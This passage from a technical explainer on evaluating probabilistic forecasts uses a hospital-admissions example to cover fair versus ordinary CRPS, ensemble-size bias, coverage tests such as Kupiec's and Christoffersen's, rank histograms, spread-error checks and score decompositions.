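With M = 3, the ordinary credit for spread is 80/18 = 4.44, so the score is 8 − 4.44 = 3.56. The fair credit is 80/12 = 6.67, so the score is 8 − 6.67 = 1.33. The ordinary credit is smaller because it averages over all nine ordered pairs, including the three that pair a member with itself and have distance zero, while the fair credit averages over only the six pairs of different members.

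The integral gives the ordinary score again. F rises by a third at each member, and H jumps from 0 to 1 at 104:

| Admissions | F | H | Squared difference × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 × 10 = 1.11 |
| 100 to 104 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 × 4 = 1.78 |
| 104 to 110 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 × 6 = 0.67 |
| Total | | | 3.56 |

The scoringrules documentation also gives both scores as averages of doubled pinball losses over the sorted members. The ordinary score uses the levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, giving losses of 2.33, 2 and 1. The fair score uses 0, 1/2 and 1, giving losses of 0, 2 and 0. At levels 0 and 1, the outermost members have zero loss as long as the outcome falls between them, which causes the training problem described below.

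A user who cares only about high values can restrict the integral to them. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference by a weight w(x). If the weight is 1 above 110 and 0 below, only patient counts above 110, which strain capacity, affect the score. For an ensemble, this is equivalent to setting any member or outcome below 110 to 110 before computing distances. The ten-member ensemble then scores 8.12 when 120 patients arrive.

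### The penalty for small ensembles

An ordinary CRPS gets worse as the ensemble gets smaller, even when the forecasting system is perfect. Suppose the M members are independent draws from F, and write D for the expected distance between two draws, E|X − X′|. Of the M² ordered pairs, M have distance zero and the other M(M − 1) have expected distance D. The expected credit is therefore

M(M − 1)D / (2M²) = D/2 − D/(2M).

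The full distribution would get a credit of D/2, so the ensemble's expected score is higher by D/(2M). Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derived this result in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* and also showed that a perfect system's expected score is D(M + 1)/(2M).

For the hospital, D is 11.28. A perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is 5.64 with the full distribution, 6.21 with ten random members and 5.75 with fifty. Ferro and colleagues point out that the improvement from adding members depends only on the ensemble's spread, not on the outcomes. So an evaluator can estimate how a ten-member system would score with fifty members by subtracting 0.04 times the average distance between its members from its ten-member score.

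The penalty can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one system draws ten members from the true distribution, which has a standard deviation of 10, and another draws fifty from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. Their expected ordinary scores are 6.21 and 6.09, so the worse system scores better because it has more members. Their expected fair scores are 5.64 and 5.92, which rank them correctly.

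A forecaster with few members can also lower the expected ordinary score by narrowing the distribution the members come from. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), calculated how much for normal distributions. If the true standard deviation is 1, the best one to sample from is 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. For the hospital, the same calculation gives:

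| Members | Expected score when sampling with the true standard deviation, 10 | Standard deviation with the lowest expected score | Expected score at that standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.46 | 3.8 | 7.46 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 6.3 | 6.76 |
| 8 | 6.35 | 7.9 | 6.27 |
| 10 | 6.21 | 8.3 | 6.15 |
| 50 | 5.75 | 9.6 | 5.75 |

The CRPS is still proper here. In the ordinary version, F is the step function of the members, and a function with only two steps approximates a normal distribution poorly. Two members close to the median approximate it better on average than two random draws. The incentive to narrow the ensemble fades quickly as members are added, and with fifty members the gain is too small to appear in the table.

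### Scoring the members or scoring the system

Statisticians disagree about which version to use. The ordinary score evaluates the members as the user receives them, while the fair score evaluates the distribution that produced them. Ferro calls a score for random samples fair if its expected value, over both the draws and the outcomes, is best when the members and the outcome come from the same distribution.

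The argument for the ordinary score is that the user has only the members to go on, and ten numbers describe tomorrow's admissions less well than fifty. A score that removes this difference hides a real disadvantage of the smaller ensemble. The ordinary score also requires no assumption about how the members arose, and it rewards well-chosen members. The evenly spaced ensemble built from the hospital's quantiles, from 83.6 to 116.4, has an expected ordinary CRPS of 5.68, about what 140 random members would get.

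The fair score is better for judging a forecasting system. Ferro argues that forecasters rarely mean their members to be a complete list of equally likely possibilities, and more often mean them as a sample. If so, the score shouldn't reward them for sampling from a distribution they don't believe in. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends similar corrections to the logarithmic score for comparing systems with different numbers of members, and when the underlying distribution is what matters. Weather centres often face both situations. ECMWF, for example, has tested a forecasting system on 65 years of past start dates with nine members each, but runs it with 100.

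Choosing between the ordinary and fair scores often makes little difference. Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. Their ordinary scores were 51 and 42 millimetres a month, and their fair scores were 49 and 39. Météo-France scored better both ways, and the standard errors, between 6.5 and 8.8, were larger than the correction. With only two or four members, the correction is much larger and can change which forecast scores better.

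An evaluator deciding which product to give a user should score each ensemble with the number of members the user will get. The fair score should be used to decide which model to develop further, provided the members are independent draws.

### When the fair score goes wrong

The fair credit for spread, an average over pairs of different members, estimates D/2 correctly only if the members are independent. If they aren't, the fair score can be too good. For example, the hospital's ten evenly spaced members have an expected fair score of 5.09, better than the true distribution's 5.64. A forecaster with two members can get an even better score by always issuing 0 and 1,000. The outcome always falls between them, so the average distance to the outcome is 500, the credit is also 500, and the score is zero every day.

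Ferro explains that no score can prevent this by inducing a forecaster to issue a random sample. For any score, some set of members has the lowest expected value, and a forecaster who is free to choose the members can always issue that set. A fair score works only when the members are known to be random draws from an unknown distribution. It also needs at least two members. With only one, the divisor M − 1 is zero, and Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists.

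Members are exchangeable if relabelling them makes no difference to their joint distribution. Exchangeability is a natural minimum requirement and is enough for the formula for the effect of ensemble size, but it isn't enough for fairness, because exchangeable members can still depend on each other. Suppose each member of the hospital's ensemble has the right distribution on its own, but the members share part of their error, so any two have a correlation of 0.5. They are then closer together on average than independent draws, so the credit is too small and the expected fair score is 7.29 instead of 5.64.

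Ferro proves that no single useful score is fair for all exchangeable ensembles. For yes-or-no events, a fair score exists if every pair of members has the same known correlation, but estimating that correlation from the ensemble being scored makes the score unfair. For another simple form of dependence, the only fair scores ignore the forecast. The problem mostly doesn't affect physics-based weather ensembles, because chaos makes their members behave much like independent draws even when forecasters choose the starting points systematically.

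### Training on a few members

The difference between the scores matters most in machine learning, where developers now train forecasting models by minimising the CRPS. Each ensemble member requires a full run of the model during training, so developers use very few members. Training on the ordinary score would therefore make the model produce too little spread, by the amount the table above shows for two or four members.

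Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024, *AIFS-CRPS*) met this problem when they built an ensemble version of ECMWF's machine-learning weather model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Their model turns random noise into differences between members and can produce any number of independent members. They trained a coarse version, with grid points about 110 kilometres apart, on four members at a time. They trained a finer version, at about 30 kilometres, on only two to save computation.

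The fair score removes the bias towards narrow ensembles, but if all members but one equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. Suppose the outcome is 104, three of four members are at 104 and the fourth is at 300. The average distance to the outcome is 196/4 = 49. The average distance between different members is 98, and half of that is subtracted, so the fair score is zero. The ordinary score is 12.25. Developers usually train with low-precision arithmetic to save computation, and Lang and colleagues warn that rounding makes such cases more likely.

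This weakness is a consequence of fairness. For yes-or-no events, Ferro shows that a fair score must give an ensemble with one wrong member the same score as a perfect one. Otherwise, a forecaster who thinks an event is unlikely could improve the expected score by making sure that no member predicts it.

Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, a weighted average of the two versions:

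almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS.

They set α to 0.95. In the three-member example this gives 0.95 × 1.33 + 0.05 × 3.56 = 1.44, and in the example with a stray member at 300 it gives 0.61, so the score now penalizes the stray member. A little of the bias returns. For the hospital, the standard deviation with the lowest expected score is 9.8 for four members and 9.5 for two, compared with 6.3 and 3.8 under the ordinary score. The model trained with this score outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in medium-range forecasts, although that comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss function.

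Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both the fair and the ordinary CRPS in *PathFM*. PathFM is a time-series model from Amazon that generates whole trajectories. In the last stage of training, they minimise the fair CRPS on eight independent trajectories, because the ordinary CRPS could favour too little spread. They evaluate the model with the ordinary CRPS of the 32 trajectories it returns. They space the random inputs to those trajectories evenly, so the trajectories aren't independent and the fair formula wouldn't apply.

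With even spacing, 32 trajectories were nearly as accurate as 256 independent ones. Training on the fair CRPS had a smaller effect, raising the model's skill on a set of forecasting tasks from 0.447 to 0.449 in a test of each design choice.

### Models that adjust members together

Many weather centres correct their raw ensembles with a statistical or neural model before issuing them, a step called post-processing. Some of these models adjust each member using information from the others. In *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, Christopher Roberts of ECMWF shows that this invalidates the fair score even if the raw members are independent draws.

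Correcting an ensemble by minimising its expected fair score can make a perfect forecast worse. Roberts tested a correction that multiplies the ensemble mean by one constant and each member's deviation from that mean by another, with both constants chosen to minimise that score. The simulated forecasts were already perfect, so the best correction was to change nothing. With ten members, the chosen constants instead shrank the mean by 9% and widened the deviations by 23%. With three members, they widened the deviations by 137%.

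In the hospital's units, the expected fair score fell from 5.64 to 5.56 with ten members and to 4.46 with three, although the forecasts had got worse. The adjusted members share a common mean, so they are no longer independent draws, and the fair score gives too much credit for spread. Minimising the ordinary score kept the spread in line with the error of the ensemble mean, but the members varied too little from one forecast to the next.

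The same thing happened with a neural network. Roberts corrected forecasts of weekly temperature using an existing design in which ensemble members exchange information through attention. The corrected ensemble's spread was about 1.2 times the error of its mean after training on nine members, and 2.8 times after training on three. The version trained on nine members also seemed to improve forecasts of departures from the average climate two to six weeks ahead. But when Roberts applied it to 100-member ensembles, the forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones.

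An alternative network that adjusts each member separately, using attention across forecast weeks instead of across members, gave almost the same results whether trained on three or nine members. It also worked equally well on ensembles of nine and 100 members. Its benefits came mostly from removing average temperature errors, and Roberts presents it as a demonstration, not a finished method. An adjustment can improve the fair CRPS while making the forecasts worse, so an adjusted ensemble's spread should be checked separately against its errors.

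### The logarithmic score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score

The logarithmic score, where higher is better, needs a probability density at the outcome. An ensemble has no density because it puts all its probability on its members, so an evaluator must fit a smooth distribution to them before computing the score.

One common method is kernel dressing, which places a small bell curve on each member and averages the curves. If each curve is normal with width h, the density at the outcome is

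f(y) = (1/(M × h)) Σ φ((y − xᵢ)/h),

where φ is the standard normal density. The evaluator has to choose h, and the score can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose 130 patients arrive, eleven more than the highest of the hospital's ten members. The logarithmic score is −19.0 with a width of 2, −7.2 with a width of 5 and −5.7 with a width of 10. The true normal distribution would score −7.7. The CRPS of the same ten members is 24.4 and needs no such choice.

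A wide kernel also widens the forecast. With h = 10, the dressed distribution has a standard deviation of 13.8, although the members alone had about the right spread. Ferro notes that scoring a fitted distribution evaluates both the fitting method and the ensemble. Bosse adds that the method suits counts poorly, because it estimates a continuous density from whole numbers. Hospital admissions are counts, but at around 100 a day the difference is small.

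Another method is to fit a normal distribution with the members' mean and standard deviation. The resulting score depends on ensemble size, as the ordinary CRPS does. For the hospital, the expected logarithmic score is −3.72 for the true distribution, −3.87 with ten random members and −3.74 with fifty. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* derives a correction that removes this bias and makes the score fair. Ensembles from physical models had better corrected scores than ones based only on past climate, whatever the number of members.

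The Dawid–Sebastiani score avoids the density altogether. It uses only the forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

DSS = ((y − μ)/σ)² + 2 log σ.

Lower scores are better. If 120 patients arrive, the ten-member ensemble, which has a mean of 100.3 and a standard deviation of 10.0, scores 3.87 + 4.61 = 8.48. The squared term penalises outcomes that are far from the mean relative to the forecast's spread, and the logarithm penalises wide forecasts. The formula is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution, apart from a constant and a factor of −2, so it has the same bias in small ensembles.

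The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but can't distinguish between forecasts that share a mean and a standard deviation. A forecast that puts half its probability on 90 and half on 110 gets the same score as the hospital's normal distribution for every outcome, even though it gives 100 admissions zero probability. The CRPS does distinguish them. When outcomes follow the normal distribution, the expected CRPS is 6.67 for the two-point forecast and 5.64 for the normal one.

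## Coverage tests and calibration checks

A mean score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so it doesn't show whether a poor forecaster is biased, overconfident or just badly informed. Evaluators therefore check calibration separately. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval or at or below a quantile.

A forecaster who knows nothing can get coverage exactly right, so coverage is a check and not a score. Suppose a hospital forecaster issues an interval from minus infinity to infinity on nine days out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth. The coverage is 90%, but the intervals contain no information about admissions. Higher coverage also isn't always better, since 97% is as wrong as 83% for a 90% interval. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) therefore pairs coverage with the average length of the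 intervals. The interval score combines the two, and it would be infinite on nine of this forecaster's ten days.

### Counting the misses

Call it a miss when the outcome falls outside the interval. If a 90% interval is calibrated and the misses are independent, the number of misses in 100 forecasts behaves like the number of heads from 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how probable the observed misses are under the stated miss rate p with how probable they are under the observed rate. For x misses in n forecasts, the statistic is

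LR = 2 × [x × ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) × ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))].

If the true miss rate equals the claimed rate p, the likelihood-ratio statistic LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 17 misses in 100 forecasts of a 90% interval, the two terms are 17 × ln(1.7) = 9.02 and 83 × ln(0.83/0.9) = −6.72. Doubling their sum gives LR = 4.60, so the evaluator rejects the claimed coverage at the 5% level. With 16 misses, LR is 3.45, so the evaluator does not reject it.

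With 100 forecasts, a 90% interval passes the test if it misses between 5 and 16 outcomes, which is an observed coverage of 84% to 95%. The test is weak at this sample size, so a forecaster whose intervals really cover only 85% of outcomes fails it about one time in three.

Coverage is even harder to test at extreme levels. For example, banks forecast a 1% value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only 1% of trading days. In a year of 250 trading days, a bank passes Kupiec's test at the 5% level if it has one to six exceedances. A bank with a true exceedance rate of 2%, twice what it claims, passes about three times in four.

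An evaluator with a quantile forecast should test the two ends of an interval separately. Suppose ten of 100 outcomes miss the hospital's 90% interval and all ten are above it. The interval passes with a statistic of zero, but both ends fail when tested separately. The upper end, the 0.95 quantile, has ten outcomes above it instead of the expected five, for a statistic of 4.13. The lower end has no outcomes below it instead of the expected five, for a statistic of 10.26. However, if every level is tested, a calibrated forecaster with 23 levels has a much higher than 5% chance of failing at least one test.

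### Misses that come in runs

Kupiec's test uses only the number of misses, not their order, so it cannot distinguish hospital forecasts that miss on ten scattered days from those that miss on ten days of the same flu wave, though the problems differ. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised the literature for testing only overall coverage, even where the variability of outcomes clearly changed over time.

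Christoffersen's test of independence estimates one miss rate for days that follow a miss and another for days that follow a hit, then compares their fit with that of a single rate for all days. Suppose the hospital's 90% interval has exactly ten misses in 100 days, in five pairs of consecutive days, with none on the first or last day. Five of the ten days that follow a miss are misses (50%), as are five of the 89 days that follow a hit (5.6%). Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 12.4, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Independent misses would have produced about one consecutive pair. Adding Kupiec's statistic, which is zero here, gives a joint test of coverage and independence with two degrees of freedom and a threshold of 5.99.

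This test uses only the previous day, so it would not detect misses that recur every Monday. Engle and Manganelli's 2004 dynamic quantile test also uses earlier days. For a quantile at level τ, define V as 1 − τ when the outcome is at or below the quantile and −τ when it is above. If the forecaster has used everything they knew, V averages zero regardless of what happened before. The evaluator regresses V on a constant and its last four values, and rejects if the coefficients are jointly too far from zero. The statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by τ(1 − τ), which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. A later variant adds the forecast itself to the regression.

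With only the constant, the statistic is an alternative to Kupiec's, and the two can disagree close to the threshold. For the interval above, with 16 misses in 100, it is 4.0, which rejects, while Kupiec's is 3.45, which does not. Both rely on approximations, so a result this close to the threshold shouldn't decide anything important.

In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) arrange these tests into one family, each conditioning on more information than the one before. They apply the tests to value-at-risk forecasts for S&P 500 futures on 3,617 trading days from 2008 to the start of 2022. One forecasting method, historical simulation, reports the empirical quantile of the previous 250 days.

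| Historical simulation | 1% level | 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a loss beyond the forecast | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Kupiec's test, p-value | 0.137 | 0.700 |
| Christoffersen's joint test, p-value | 0.149 | 0.006 |
| Dynamic quantile test, p-value | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

The forecast based on a quantile of the past 250 days has close to the right overall coverage at both levels. But that quantile hardly moves when a crisis starts, so the large losses that exceed it cluster together. At the 1% level, only the dynamic quantile test gives a p-value low enough to reject the forecast.

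### Overlapping horizons

Kupiec's test and tests for clustering give misleading results when forecasts overlap. If the hospital forecasts total admissions for the next seven days every morning, successive forecasts share six days. One unexpectedly busy day therefore raises seven totals in a row, so even a perfect forecaster's misses come in runs.

Suppose the daily totals are independent and the evaluator tests the median on 100 of these overlapping forecasts. If the forecasts are perfect, 50 outcomes should fall below the median on average. The standard deviation of this count would be 5 without the overlap, but is about 11 with it. Kupiec's test rejects when the count is 40 or fewer or 60 or more, so a perfect forecaster fails about 40% of the time instead of 6%.

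One remedy is to keep every seventh forecast, which removes the overlap but leaves only 14 of the 100. Another is to keep them all and use a variance estimate that allows for correlation between nearby days, as Dimitriadis and Puke do in their tests. A dynamic quantile test of these forecasts should use only misses from at least seven days earlier, because the forecaster couldn't have known the more recent ones.

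### Reliability diagrams for quantiles

Correct average coverage can hide errors that vary with the forecast. Suppose half of the hospital's days are quiet, with an expected total of 90, and half are busy, with an expected total of 110, both with a standard deviation of 10. The true 0.9 quantiles are 102.8 and 122.8. A forecaster who adjusts too little for the type of day issues 107.5 for quiet days and 119.9 for busy ones. Admissions stay at or below the forecast on 96% of quiet days and 84% of busy days, which averages 90%. The forecaster passes Kupiec's test, but a hospital that sets its bed numbers by these forecasts runs short on 16% of busy days instead of the intended 10%.

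Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles*, call coverage a form of unconditional calibration and use quantile reliability diagrams to check conditional calibration. The horizontal axis shows the forecast quantile, and the vertical axis shows the quantile, at the same level, of the outcomes on the days when the forecaster issued that value. For a calibrated forecaster, all the points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for quiet days, (107.5, 102.8), is below the diagonal, and the point for busy days, (119.9, 122.8), is above it. The line through them is steeper than the diagonal, which suggests that the forecasts vary too little.

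Forecasters rarely issue the same number twice, so the evaluator must estimate the actual quantile by pooling outcomes from similar forecasts. Fixed bins are simple, but the diagram can change with the choice of bins. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises and so needs no bins. Dimitriadis and Puke fit a straight line by quantile regression. Each quantile level needs its own diagram, and at levels such as 0.99, usually too few outcomes exceed the forecast to estimate the curve accurately.

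### The probability integral transform and the rank histogram

When the forecast is a full distribution function F, one histogram can check calibration at all levels at once. For each outcome y, the evaluator computes the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than y. In the hospital example, an outcome of 112.8 patients, if it were possible, would give a PIT of 0.9. For a calibrated continuous forecast, the PIT is at or below any value u exactly when the outcome is at or below the quantile at level u, which happens with probability u. Over many forecasts, the PIT values should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram should be flat.

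An ensemble has no smooth F, but *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) describes the rank histogram as the discrete counterpart. The evaluator sorts the M members together with the outcome and records the outcome's position, from 1 to M + 1. The ten members from the first day are 86, 89, 95, 96, 98, 99, 103, 107, 111 and 119. An outcome of 101 has six members below it and gets rank 7, and an outcome of 120 gets rank 11. Admissions are whole numbers, so ties occur, and the evaluator breaks them at random.

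The outcome's possible ranks among the M ensemble members should be equally likely if the outcome is exchangeable with the members, meaning that it is statistically indistinguishable from them apart from its label. Exchangeability makes all (M + 1)! orderings of the M + 1 values equally probable. The outcome holds any given position in M! of them, so each rank has probability M!/(M + 1)! = 1/(M + 1). For ten members that is 1/11, or 9.1%.

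A histogram that isn't flat usually indicates what is wrong, and *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the standard reading. A U shape means that the outcome is too often outside the ensemble, so the members are too close together. A dome means that they are too far apart. A slope means bias. When outcomes follow the hospital's usual normal distribution, ten random members give these shares at the two ends:

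| Distribution of the members | Outcome below all ten | Outcome above all ten | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | Flat |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 5 | 23.0% | 23.0% | U |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 15 | 3.8% | 3.8% | Dome |
| Mean 95, standard deviation 10 | 3.8% | 18.5% | Rising slope |

Some evaluators reduce the histogram to two numbers. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) rescales the rank to run from 0 to 1, then compares its mean with 1/2 to detect bias and its variance with 1/12 to detect too much or too little spread. For small ensembles, 1/12 is noticeably too low. If the rank of an M-member ensemble is uniform, its rescaled variance is (M + 2)/(12M), which is 0.100 for ten members, whereas 1/12 is 0.083. Comparing with 1/12 therefore makes a calibrated ten-member ensemble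 look as if it has too little spread.

Chance alone makes rank histograms uneven. A year of daily forecasts with ten members puts about 33 outcomes in each bin, give or take five or six. With 50 members, each of the 51 bins gets about seven outcomes, and few shapes would be distinguishable from noise. The review *Forecasting* (2020) recommends choosing the number of bins according to the size of the test set, which in practice means merging neighbouring ranks.

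Evaluators often test the flatness of the rank histogram with a chi-squared test, which assumes that the ranks are independent. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) shows with simple examples that ranks are not independent in general, and develops tests that allow for correlation over time. These tests rely on the finding that correlations between the ranks of a reliable ensemble decay quickly. The ordinary chi-squared test requires forecasts far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

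Errors in the recorded outcome also distort the shape of the rank histogram. If the hospital's records have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, a perfect ensemble with a standard deviation of 10 gets a slightly U-shaped histogram, because the recorded totals have a standard deviation of 11.2. Adding random errors of the same size to the members before ranking them removes the U shape.

### Flat histograms from bad forecasts

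A flat rank histogram doesn't prove that an ensemble is calibrated. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, demonstrated this by mixing three faulty forecasts, two with opposite biases and one with too much spread. In the hospital's units, suppose the true mean is always 100 and the true standard deviation 10. The ten members come from a normal distribution with mean 95 and standard deviation 10 on a third of days, mean 105 and standard deviation 10 on another third, and mean 100 and standard deviation 13 on the rest.

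A rank histogram can be nearly flat even when the forecast is wrong every day. Suppose a ten-member ensemble is biased high on some days, biased low on others, and too wide on the rest. The two biases together put too many outcomes at the ends of the histogram, and the wide ensemble puts too few there. Averaged over all days, the outcome is above all ten members 9.2% of the time, against 9.1% for a perfect ensemble, and the other ranks are nearly equal too. No realistic amount of data would reveal the difference in the histogram. Scores do reveal the errors, because the expected CRPS of the three underlying distributions averages 6.14, against 5.64 for the true one. Separate histograms for each kind of day would also reveal them, if the evaluator knew how to sort the days.

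The remedy is to stratify by drawing separate histograms for, say, days when the ensemble mean was high and days when it was low. The groups must depend only on what was known when the forecast was issued. If the evaluator instead selects the days with the highest admissions, even a perfect ensemble will seem too low, because the outcome was surprisingly high on those days.

### Spread and error

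Weather centres also compare an ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, with variance σ², the outcome varies around the true mean with variance σ² and the ensemble mean varies around it with variance σ²/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

σ² + σ²/M = ((M + 1)/M) × σ².

The relation holds more generally whenever the outcome is exchangeable with the members. The evaluator estimates σ² by the average ensemble variance, computed with divisor M − 1. With ten members, the hospital's average variance should be 100 and its mean squared error 110. Someone who forgets the factor 1 + 1/M will see an error 10% larger than the variance and conclude that a perfect ensemble has too little variance. With three members the expected error is 133, so the gap grows to 33%. The evaluator should also average the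 variances, not the standard deviations, because the standard deviation of ten random draws averages 9.7 here rather than 10.

Roberts used this kind of comparison to find that post-processed weather ensembles had become too wide even though their fair CRPS had improved. But a constant bias of 5 admissions adds 25 to the squared error, which can be mistaken for a lack of spread. Errors in the recorded outcomes also add their variance, so the evaluator has to estimate and subtract it.

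More seriously, forecasts can have the right spread on average and still be very bad. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) show this in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* by simulating 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. In one experiment, the outcomes have variance 1 over the whole period, while each member has variance 4 over the same period. Yet the average variance within an ensemble is 0.70 and the mean squared error is 0.71, which matches the 51/50 ratio that the relation requires. The rank histogram is also flat.

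But the members vary far too much from one forecast to the next. When the ensemble predicts something well above average, the outcome is usually among its lowest members. Multiplying every ensemble mean by 0.54 would cut the mean squared error from 0.71 to 0.02. In another experiment, the members varied too little from one forecast to the next, and the ensemble passed the same two checks.

A reliability diagram for events does expose the problem. It plots the forecast probability of an event, such as more than 110 admissions, against how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. In the experiment with excess variance, the ensembles gave extreme events far too much probability. Dirkson and Buehner argue that the same pattern is plausible in operational weather forecasts, and that tuning the spread to match the error can make forecasts worse. They recommend three statistics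 at each location and lead time: the difference between the long-run means of members and outcomes, the difference between their long-run variances, and the difference between the correlation of two members and the correlation of a member with the outcome. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, up to sampling noise.

### Which checks suit which form

The rank argument also determines the coverage of an ensemble's range. If a ten-member ensemble is calibrated, the outcome falls below the lowest member one time in 11 and above the highest one time in 11, so the range covers 9/11 of outcomes, or 82%. In general, the range of a calibrated M-member ensemble covers (M − 1)/(M + 1) of outcomes, which is 90% for 19 members and 96% for 50.

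Using the wrong miss rate can make a coverage test reject a calibrated ensemble. Suppose 18 of 100 outcomes fall outside the range of the hospital's ten ensemble members. An evaluator who treats that range as a 90% interval gets a Kupiec statistic of 5.89 and rejects calibration at the 5% level. With the correct miss rate of 2/11, the statistic is nearly zero.

A quantile forecast gives a coarser histogram because the evaluator can see only which two quantiles the outcome fell between. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 levels make 24 bins of unequal probability. The lowest three should hold 1%, 1.5% and 2.5% of outcomes, the next 18 should hold 5% each, and the highest three mirror the lowest. The evaluator has to divide each bin's count by its expected count before reading the shape, or a perfect forecaster's histogram will look like a dome. The outer bins also fill slowly, since a year of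 weekly forecasts for one state should put only about one outcome in the two outermost bins together. Nine deciles make ten bins of 10% each, which are easier to read but give less information about the tails.

| Check | Quantile forecast | Ensemble forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exact test at each reported level | Ranges between members, in steps of 1/(M + 1) |
| Histogram | One bin for each gap between levels, often unequal | M + 1 equally likely ranks |
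| Reliability diagram | One for each reported level | One for each event of interest |
| Spread against error | Not possible, since the list has no mean or variance | Possible with two or more members |

All of these concern one quantity at a time. Rank histograms for trajectories need a rule for ordering whole paths.

### Splitting a mean score into its parts

Calibration checks and scores can rank forecasters in opposite orders, and a score decomposition explains why. The idea goes back to Allan Murphy's work on the Brier score in 1973. The evaluator computes three averages over the same outcomes: the score of the original forecasts, the score of the same forecasts after recalibration, and the score of one constant forecast that uses only the overall distribution of outcomes. Then

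mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much recalibrating improves the score, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, and it measures how well the forecaster separates high days from low days. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, which is the same for every forecaster. The WIS also splits into width and penalties, but those penalties differ from miscalibration because even a calibrated forecaster has them.

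The three forecasters used earlier to illustrate calibration and sharpness show how this works. The true standard deviation around each day's expected total is 10, and the expected CRPS splits as follows:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the yearly distribution every day | 0 | 0 | 11.28 | 11.28 |
| Knows each day's expected total, states 10 | 0 | 5.64 | 11.28 | 5.64 |
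| Knows each day's expected total, claims 5 | 0.46 | 5.64 | 11.28 | 6.10 |

The overconfident forecaster fails any coverage test, while the one who issues the yearly distribution passes every test of overall coverage. But the overconfident forecaster scores much better, and widening their intervals would fix their only fault.

Dimitriadis and Puke found the same conflict in 1% value-at-risk forecasts. They compared historical simulation with GARCH, a standard model in which volatility changes from day to day, and HAR, which also uses price movements within the day.

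| Model | Kupiec's test, p-value | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.114 |
| GARCH | 0.001 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 4.089 |
| HAR | below 0.001 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 4.018 |

Uncertainty is 5.579 for all three. Only historical simulation passes Kupiec's test, and it has by far the worst loss. Banking rules rely heavily on such tests, so Dimitriadis and Puke warn that a bank's best model could be rejected and a slow, uninformative one accepted. They add that calibration is easy for a forecast that barely changes and much harder for one that responds to news.

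The parts can also differ clearly when the total does not. The same paper compares two surveys of expected US inflation over 154 quarters, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers. The difference in mean squared error is not significant (p = 0.284), and the two are about equally calibrated, but the professionals' discrimination is significantly better (p = 0.037). A test of the total includes noise from both parts, which can hide a difference in one of them.

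The decomposition depends on how the evaluator recalibrates the forecasts. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on the same forecasts. For one-day-ahead rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, a 52-member ensemble has a mean CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 1.21. Hans Hersbach's 2000 method gives a miscalibration of 0.08. Recalibrating the probability of exceeding each threshold gives 0.16, and recalibrating each quantile gives 0.18. Arnold and colleagues' own method, which recalibrates whole distributions while keeping higher forecasts higher, gives 0.34. Pooling only identical forecasts gives 0.75, the entire score, because no two forecasts are identical and each "recalibrated" forecast is therefore just the outcome itself.

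Hersbach's version is popular for ensembles. Its reliability term measures how far the rank histogram is from flat, weighted by the gaps between members, so it shares the histogram's weakness. In Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, this term is close to zero for the same unreliable ensembles that produce flat histograms. The discrimination term can also be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of information.

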